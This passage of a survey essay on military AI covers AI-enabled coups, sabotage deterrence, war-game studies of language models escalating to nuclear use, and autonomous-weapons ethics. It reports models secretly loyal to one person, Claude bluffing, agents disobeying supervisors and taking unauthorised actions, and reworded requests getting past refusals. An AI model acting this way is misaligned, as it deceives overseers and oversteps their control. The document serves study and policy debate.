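As of mid-2025, Dubber and Lazar had found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought such an agent would be weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network, but they expected that ability to improve quickly. Finding enough hidden computing power may therefore be the more lasting obstacle.

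### Forces that need nobody's consent

Scharre's observation that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds applies to seizing power as well as keeping it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that fully replaced soldiers could remove this protection. Forethought, a research organisation, describes four ways to stage a coup with them:

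- The army builds its machines to obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal.
- An AI developer secretly makes its models loyal to one person, and the army later uses them in its weapons or to design them.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else seizes some of the army's machines and disables others.
- An official or company uses AI to design and build a private force quickly and in secret.

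The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could stop other forces from intervening. All four routes require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report.

Military competition could make losing control of AI more likely because a country that fears losing a war may deploy AI systems before deciding whom they should obey. Armies take their chains of command very seriously and can be expected to test such systems thoroughly. Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious, but thinks a crisis could override their caution. It adds that a developer could give a system a secret loyalty long before any army tested it. Such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, but Forethought expects more capable AI to hide it better.

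One of Forethought's remedies is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders. This conflicts with the aim of keeping people in control, because a machine that can reject an order based on its own reading of the law may also reject a lawful one. Forethought also proposes dividing authority among several officials, which avoids much of this problem because machines can then follow orders without being under any one person's control.

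A simple version would require several officers to approve an attack but let any one of them stop it. The power to stop also needs limits, because a plotter who could switch off every unit loyal to the government would need only a small force of his own to seize power.

A coup could also lead to the more familiar loss of control, in which an AI with objectives of its own takes power for itself. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check.

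### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it win the race to superintelligence. They reasoned that a state with the only superintelligence could overpower all the others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. Either way, rivals would have reason to disrupt the project's software or, in the extreme, destroy its data centres. They concluded that if every state knew this, none would dare to bid for dominance.

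They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up in it by default. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before a rival finishes building its AI, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first.

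Mazarr had already criticised the idea with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). He doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the state may as well keep building and hope the sabotage fails.

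Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that threats can be useful even if the rival keeps building AI. States could reserve their most serious threats for the most dangerous methods, which would push the rival towards safer ones. A rival that wanted to ignore the threats would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when their AI is probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could grow enormously once AI systems do AI research without humans, and they propose that reaching this point should trigger sabotage. They don't think the threshold has to be exact, since nobody knows precisely which cyberattack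 would provoke an American nuclear response, and no one has wanted to test it.

The comparison with cyberattacks isn't very close. A state knows when it has shut down another country's power grid, but a laboratory can hand its research over to AI so gradually that its own managers may not know exactly when people stopped contributing.

Foreign spies would find it even harder. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. False alarms could be as dangerous as missed progress. Suppose a rival crosses the line in one year out of twenty, and spies detect 90% of crossings but also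 report a crossing in 10% of the years without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but a policy of attacking on warning makes each false alarm more dangerous. They want inspections and other verification to reduce the uncertainty. But in the racing model, teams usually cut more safety when they know more. The model leaves out agreements and sabotage, so the two views are compatible if states use what they learn to enforce limits, not just to see how far ahead they are.

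RAND researchers have since proposed strategies that accept the race. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other and makes its own systems harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and try neither to win the race nor to slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a race between secretive, heavily protected projects would lead to panic.

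Protection can also make AI harder for anyone to shut down. Mazarr proposes hiding data centres, spreading them out and adding backups, which makes sense as a defence against enemy attack. But if an AI system escaped its owner's control, the owner would have more computers to find and switch off. Mazarr's plan also includes work on alignment and control, and the better the protection, the more would depend on that work succeeding.

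## How do today's AI models behave when given military decisions?

Armed forces are starting to use general-purpose AI models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project meant to draft operation plans with these models and test them in simulated wars. People would still give the orders, but a model that drafts the options influences which orders they consider.

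Researchers have had AI models act as commanders and advisers in invented crises. The results vary widely, even for the same model. GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in nearly every run of one experiment but almost never chose them in another. The design of the experiment seems to affect the results at least as much as the choice of model.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run fictional countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. They chose peaceful actions more often than hostile ones, but all of them escalated, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. In rare cases, they launched nuclear strikes.

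*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and AI models played the same two-move crisis game between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on how the researchers ran the game. For example, results differed when a model wrote out a discussion between the players instead of stating the team's moves directly. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, so they were a poor substitute for a group of experts.

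### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received a description of each action but not its score, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

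In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike. Claude reached it in 12 of its 14 games, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the enemy, even when losing badly.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of these cases and several tactical strikes in the other.

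GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won six. Payne suspects that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, which may explain part of the difference. In one, whoever hesitated faced total annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

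Claude's announcements to the enemy became less reliable as the crisis grew. At low levels its actions matched them 84% of the time, but at middle levels it acted more aggressively than announced 70% of the time. Bluffing an enemy is ordinary strategy, so this is limited evidence that Claude would endanger its own side. It would be much more worrying if a model misled the officers supervising it.

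### How much of this was the game?

The figure of 20 games out of 21 probably overstates how often the models chose to fire. The two gravest threats score 850 and 950, so a side that only threatened to destroy cities also counts as having passed 450. Payne reports three cases of such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so up to three of the 20 games may have involved no strike. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, could also turn a nuclear threat into a strike.

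More importantly, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. There were no human players for comparison, and they might well have escalated too. The rate of nuclear use was remarkably high by historical standards, as Payne says, but governments in real crises do not gain territory each time they act more violently than their rival.

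A better comparison would be with people playing the same game. Lamparth's study compared models with human experts in conventional crises, but its game had no nuclear options, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out. So none of these experiments shows whether models use nuclear weapons more readily than people would under the same rules.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation but at first found little. Their models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could set their own aims and write any move they liked. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

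This suggests that a fixed objective can make a model escalate, which fits Russell's worry about machines that pursue fixed objectives. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting models make free moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they say they do not know which difference mattered.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where only the state they advised had nuclear weapons, so a launch brought certain victory without retaliation. Each model advised the state on the last turn, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, with 30 runs per condition. The instructions did not mention civilians.

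In one version, the model's side was so far ahead that it would have won without launching, but GPT-5.2 still launched in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told Claude to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%; when the analysis was in Japanese, it was 37%. An instruction unrelated to the military situation can therefore greatly change how often a model launches.

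Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, looked for tendencies that persist despite such changes. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about crises, and placed real countries in them. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten conventional or nuclear force, or use either. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers and to threaten it in 8% to 22%.

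GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments:

| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or more in 1 appearance out of 6 |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a state for 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or more in 8 out of 8 |
| Touchent | One move, in which launching wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the version |
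| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options | Used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because Payne counts a model's appearances in games with many turns, while Jensen's team counts single answers. Suppose a model chooses nuclear use 1.9% of the time, the highest rate in Jensen's benchmark, and each choice is independent. Over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, it would do so at least once in 26% of games. That is still far below what Payne found, so differences in the stories and rules probably explain much of the rest.

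Models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. An officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model recommended one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

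### Would the models obey the law of war?

AI models usually refuse openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as attacks on civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and GPT-4o refused over 98%.

GPT-4o did worse when it had to choose the targets itself. A request to bomb civilians is plainly illegal, but a commander choosing among targets has to recognize which ones the law protects. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three attacked some civilian objects. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average harm score rising from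 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with country names removed and legal difficulties built in. It found that the main problem was models failing to notice those difficulties. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 31%. The most common violation was disproportionate force, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

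Models that refused more scenarios did not always comply better with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude complied with the law more often. The commercial models all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar.

These scores call for some caution because the three AI models that judged the answers were also among the models tested. The judges used checklists written by military lawyers. They decided by majority vote, so no model could pass its own answers alone, but all three may miss the same errors.

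It is also unclear whether longer reasoning makes a model safer. Li and colleagues found that explicit reasoning reduced accidental violations. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports an experiment in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and launches became more common when Touchent instructed models to write out an analysis in English. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model identify a hospital but also helps it work out when the game rewards a launch.

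Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested newer ones by asking them to mark military targets in drone and satellite images. Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of responses to plain requests, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 6% of responses to drone images. Rewording the requests overcame many of the refusals.

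Marking a tank is legal, and the percentages do not measure accuracy. The models' mistakes are more troubling. Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medical staff, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. In a satellite photograph of Minab, Iran, Opus 5.5 marked a school beside a military compound in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. A US strike had hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The experiment is not evidence that Claude played any part in the strike.

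Newer models are not reliably more cautious. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. Because behavior varies this much between versions, Payne's results could overstate or understate the risk from the models now in use.

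### From war games to military agents

Armies have reasons to want AI agents, which plan and act over many steps instead of answering one question. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can do some intelligence work that once required scarce experts. But *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents reduce the role of human judgment through the same features that make them useful, such as initiative and the ability to interpret information. For example, an agent that decides which reports matter influences the plan of attack before an officer sees it.

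The experiments support some concern about such agents. Payne's models adapted their plans over many turns. In the experiment where better reasoning did not help, simulated agents disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that AI laboratories also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents in 2026.

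Those disclosures are in one way stronger evidence than the games, because the incidents cannot be blamed on a rule that rewards escalation. But we cannot calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. An unauthorised action also does not by itself show that an agent would resist being shut down. The practical lesson for an army is to limit what an agent can do rather than rely only on instructions.

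A good record in war games would not justify relaxing those limits. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that such games can expose failures but cannot show that a model is safe for real use. GPT-5.2, for example, would have seemed like one of the safer models to someone who had watched only Payne's games without deadlines.

We can learn little from these results about the software that steers today's attack drones. The image-recognition network reportedly found in Russia's V2U could not play Payne's game, because it does not negotiate, bluff or work out how to win before a deadline. General-purpose models are also hard to run on a drone. The small ones that Li and colleagues ran on a gaming laptop took about half a minute per decision, and compressing Llama to save memory cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

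A large model could still affect a drone without running on it. Vals AI warned that AI tools could help produce training data for autonomous targeting systems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). If a model labels ambulances as targets and nobody corrects the labels, a drone trained on that data may learn to attack ambulances.

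## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Some people think a machine should never choose whom to kill, however well it chooses. They usually argue that nobody would be to blame for a wrongful killing, that such a death violates the victim's dignity, or that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. Each of these arguments makes it hard to explain why artillery is acceptable. The main argument on the other side is that machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, but there is very little evidence for this so far.

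### Who is to blame?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. This is not a malfunction. The software registers that they are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to try:

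1. A war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine learned behaviour they could not predict.
3. The commander is not to blame, because she did not control the machine's choice.
4. The machine is not to blame, because blame makes sense only for something that people can punish, and a machine cannot suffer.
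5. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them. He adds that the families of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

The argument does not apply to today's drones, as Sparrow more or less accepts. He compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. A drone like Russia's V2U, which reportedly just detects objects, presumably cannot recognise a surrender. An officer who launches it at troops who may surrender can be blamed for recklessness, because he knowingly takes a serious risk without a good enough reason.

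In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) extend this reply to much cleverer machines. Sparrow had compared such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to take the blame. Simpson and Müller answer that when the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army kill people, Joseph Kony and the other adults who armed them are clearly to blame. They argue that it is negligent to give a weapon to a person or a machine that isn't competent to use it.

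This works less well when the machine has a good record. If the aircraft had spared surrendering soldiers in 9,999 of 10,000 realistic tests before it bombed the column, launching it would not have been obviously reckless. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, and compare it to a bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. If building a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money, the deaths are nobody's fault. For weapons, they want regulators to set the required reliability, engineers to meet it, and commanders to use the weapons only in the conditions that the requirement covers. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame, but some deaths may still be nobody's fault.

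Himmelreich (2019) disputes the third premise instead. He argues that a commander who is free not to launch controls whether the weapon does harm, even if she doesn't control each choice it makes. This seems right, but he deliberately sets aside what the commander knew. After 9,999 successful tests, her best excuse is that she had no reason to expect a massacre, and his argument doesn't refute that excuse.

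Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Families of those killed would at least know who had accepted responsibility. But an innocent man who volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence does not become guilty of the murder. The proposal is more convincing if the person who signs can also forbid the launch.

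Criminal law may leave a wider responsibility gap than morality does. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent or knowledge, so recklessness might not be enough for a conviction. Commanders can also be guilty if they had reason to know that subordinates would commit crimes and did nothing, but a machine cannot commit a crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of other doctrines that might fill the gap.

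GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, describes a more practical problem in which commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers each understand only part of the system. The difficulty is that too many people contributed, and a state could deal with much of this by assigning duties before anyone launches the weapon.

Even if a small gap in responsibility remains, it's unclear why it should rule out a weapon. Soldiers also kill people through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves blame. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. A machine that fails once in 10,000 attacks, used by an army that punishes careless launches, doesn't seem to be such a weapon.

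### Dying without a human judgment

In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warned that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable even if they could follow the law, because robots should not have the power of life and death over people. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes him as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality". He asked for a moratorium, not the ban in the headline. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, states first debated these weapons in an international forum when they discussed his report in May 2013.

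The philosopher Peter Asaro had similarly argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to hand lethal decisions to machines, because a killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged it to be justified. On this view, letting an autonomous weapon decide to kill an enemy soldier wrongs the soldier, even if a human could lawfully have shot them.

The usual reply is that a shell doesn't judge anyone either. A gunner who shells a trench rarely knows who is in it. Sparrow later based his own case on respect. In response, *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues that using autonomous weapons shows an enemy the same respect as using widely accepted weapons. Landmines are a weaker example for this reply, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow thinks mines are wrong for much the same reason as autonomous weapons.

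Defenders of the dignity argument must say how much human judgment it requires, because it could also apply to artillery. If a person must consider each victim, most shelling is wrong too. If a person only has to consider each attack, an officer who sends a drone to search one field for ten minutes may have done so about as well as a gunner does, but an officer who sends it to search a city for nine hours has not. The argument therefore supports limits on where and how long a weapon searches better than it supports a ban on every machine that selects a target.

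Heyns's point about mortality is weaker, since the crew of a remotely piloted drone isn't risking death either. Human judgment also doesn't guarantee respect, because a soldier may judge that his victims deserve to die for their religion.

Forbidding these machines to protect dignity could also lead to more civilian deaths. If machines killed ten civilians where soldiers would have killed twenty, forbidding the machines would mean accepting ten more deaths so that a person made the decisions, and those ten people would probably not agree to that.

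### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give two further arguments. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules, so nobody can program it. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. Robillard (2018) summarises and rejects both arguments in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*.

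The first argument was stronger when programming meant writing rules. Today's models learn from examples, and the best of those Li and colleagues tested usually complied with the law of war. That is not good enough for a weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't make such judgments at all.

For the second argument, Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is fighting a just war and he never breaks the rules. Many people still think there is something wrong with his killing. If reasons matter this much, there also seems to be something wrong with killing by a machine that has no moral reasons.

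But the racist disturbs us because of his hatred, and a machine has none. A homing missile doesn't act for any reason, and we judge the reasons of the person who fired it. Someone could reply that an autonomous weapon makes choices that a missile doesn't. The argument then depends on software being able to have reasons, which Lundgren and Wood would deny. Even if the argument succeeds, Purves and his co-authors claim only that there is a moral reason against using these weapons, and saving enough lives could outweigh it.

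### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks they could. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers commit crimes partly because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or want revenge.
2. A machine feels none of this. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if the enemy destroys it.
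3. A machine can combine information from many sensors quickly, and it won't ignore evidence because it is under stress. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it.
4. Engineers can add a "governor", a program that blocks any attack that breaks the rules of war.
5. Machines could therefore come to obey the law better than soldiers do. If they did, armies would have a duty to use them wherever this spared civilians.

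Arkin argues that machines need only behave better than people, not perfectly. To show that the human standard is low, he cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Heyns took the argument seriously and reported the view that rejecting the technology outright could mean failing to protect life.

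However, a government that wants a massacre can leave out the governor, which is part of why Russell treats these weapons as a security threat. The one-way drones now in use also have no life to protect, yet three civilians still died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Arkin's comparison also favours the machine. A drone pilot in a bunker is in much less danger than an infantryman at a checkpoint and can hold fire at little personal risk, so armies could get part of the benefit while keeping a person in charge.

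Simpson and Müller turn the claim into a test with two conditions. Civilians on the other side must face a lower risk of unjust death from an army with autonomous weapons than from one with only human fighters, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. If having a person approve each strike would lower the risk further, the second condition seems to require that approval.

They insist on comparing risks for the civilians themselves, because a lower total number of deaths can hide an unfair distribution. They illustrate this with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying:

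| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everyone: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most at the expense of some | 19 million: 1 in 19 million; 1 million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Protect everyone unequally | 10 million: none; 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but a million people face five times their original risk. The last policy also distributes risk unequally, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons are acceptable if they work like the last policy, removing the risk to one side's soldiers while lowering the risk to the other side's civilians. They think the weapons are unacceptable if they protect soldiers by endangering civilians.

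To find out which it is, researchers would need records of similar attacks by soldiers and by machines, with independent counts of the civilians killed and of the people who tried to surrender. If soldiers wrongly killed someone in 1% of attacks and machines in 0.5%, a study would need about 4,700 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to count total deaths, because Russell may be right that armies would attack more often with machines.

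There seems to be no public study like this. Li and colleagues' scenarios do not show how soldiers would have scored. The models that marked surrendering soldiers in the Vals AI tests were not weapons, so their results don't refute Arkin, but they are not encouraging. Arkin has favoured a moratorium until machines can meet the standard, so his position is closer to Heyns's than their reputations suggest.

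### What does the public think?

Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. In its modern form, it protects people in cases that no treaty covers, under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents argue that these weapons may already be illegal if the public finds them abhorrent.

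Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can ban a weapon by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not declare every use of them illegal, so it would be odd if the clause restricted autonomous drones more than nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear whether the public conscience forbids autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human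 control.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
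| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The same people strongly agreed with a principle that seems to forbid it. Perhaps they made an exception for defence, or pictured "enemy units" as tanks rather than people. They would probably have given a lower rating to a drone that hunts soldiers.

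Optimism about AI also predicted people's ratings of the autonomous system more strongly than opposition to lethal autonomy did. Jungherr and colleagues measured that opposition with three questions, including the one in the table. Among people who were otherwise alike, those one standard deviation more opposed rated the system about 0.17 points lower, while those one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits to society rated it about 0.74 points higher.

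The averages may be a little too favourable, because many people (28.5% in France) said they couldn't judge any of the six uses, and opponents of lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of drone warfare.

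## What does "meaningful human control" require?

People who agree that machines should not kill without human control can still disagree about what control is, and campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have defined "meaningful human control" in several ways. Most definitions require that someone knows enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to foresee roughly what an attack will do, and is accountable for it afterwards. A person does not have to approve each shot under most of them. An army can keep a good deal of control over a weapon that picks its own targets by limiting where and for how long it searches, but only if the commander already knows something about the area.

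### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on a contradiction in British policy. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in its doctrine that a drone that reports targets was "only a small technical step" from one that fires on them by itself. The ministry thought such strikes would be legal if the drone's software properly assessed the rules of war.

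Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and that this is not enough for meaningful human control. It wanted the people who plan and launch an attack to have adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason for choosing each target. It also wanted a person to start the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible to be accountable for the result.

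Article 36 asked for this control over "individual attacks". The wording matters because the law of war requires commanders to judge each attack, though one attack may hit several objects, such as the guns of a battery. Article 36 (2016) worried that autonomous weapons would broaden what counts as a single attack. If an officer could count a nine-hour search of a province as one attack, one judgement at the start would cover every strike made during the search.

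Meaningful human control became a major theme of the first Geneva talks in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, five European states, including Germany and Austria, strongly supported human control over individual attacks. But people soon began to leave out "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that this left it unclear what people were supposed to control. For example, an army that can switch a drone off controls it in one sense, even if nobody knows what it will attack next.

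### Starting from what soldiers already do

Imagine someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired every shot, but has no idea why. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, use this case to show what the word "meaningful" should exclude. They then look at how people control existing weapons and find three components:

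1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The standard is deliberately undemanding. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets it, despite relying entirely on sensors and perhaps having only seconds to decide. The crew of a ship's automatic gun, who decide when to switch it on and can switch it off, can also meet it.

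The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre, who contrast this version with their own, reply that nobody has had full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back.

They are right about full awareness. The rock is a weaker example because little can change in the seconds before it lands. Much more can change while a drone searches for nine hours, so the power to call it off matters more.

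It is also hard to criticise current practice using a definition drawn from it. The second component leaves the hardest question to lawyers. If Sari is right that an operator who has chosen only a category of target cannot complete the legal checks before launch, many autonomous weapons fail even this undemanding standard. CNAS, where Scharre worked, told the diplomats in Geneva that it was describing how people control existing weapons, not recommending that states adopt the concept (CNAS 2015).

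### Tracking and tracing

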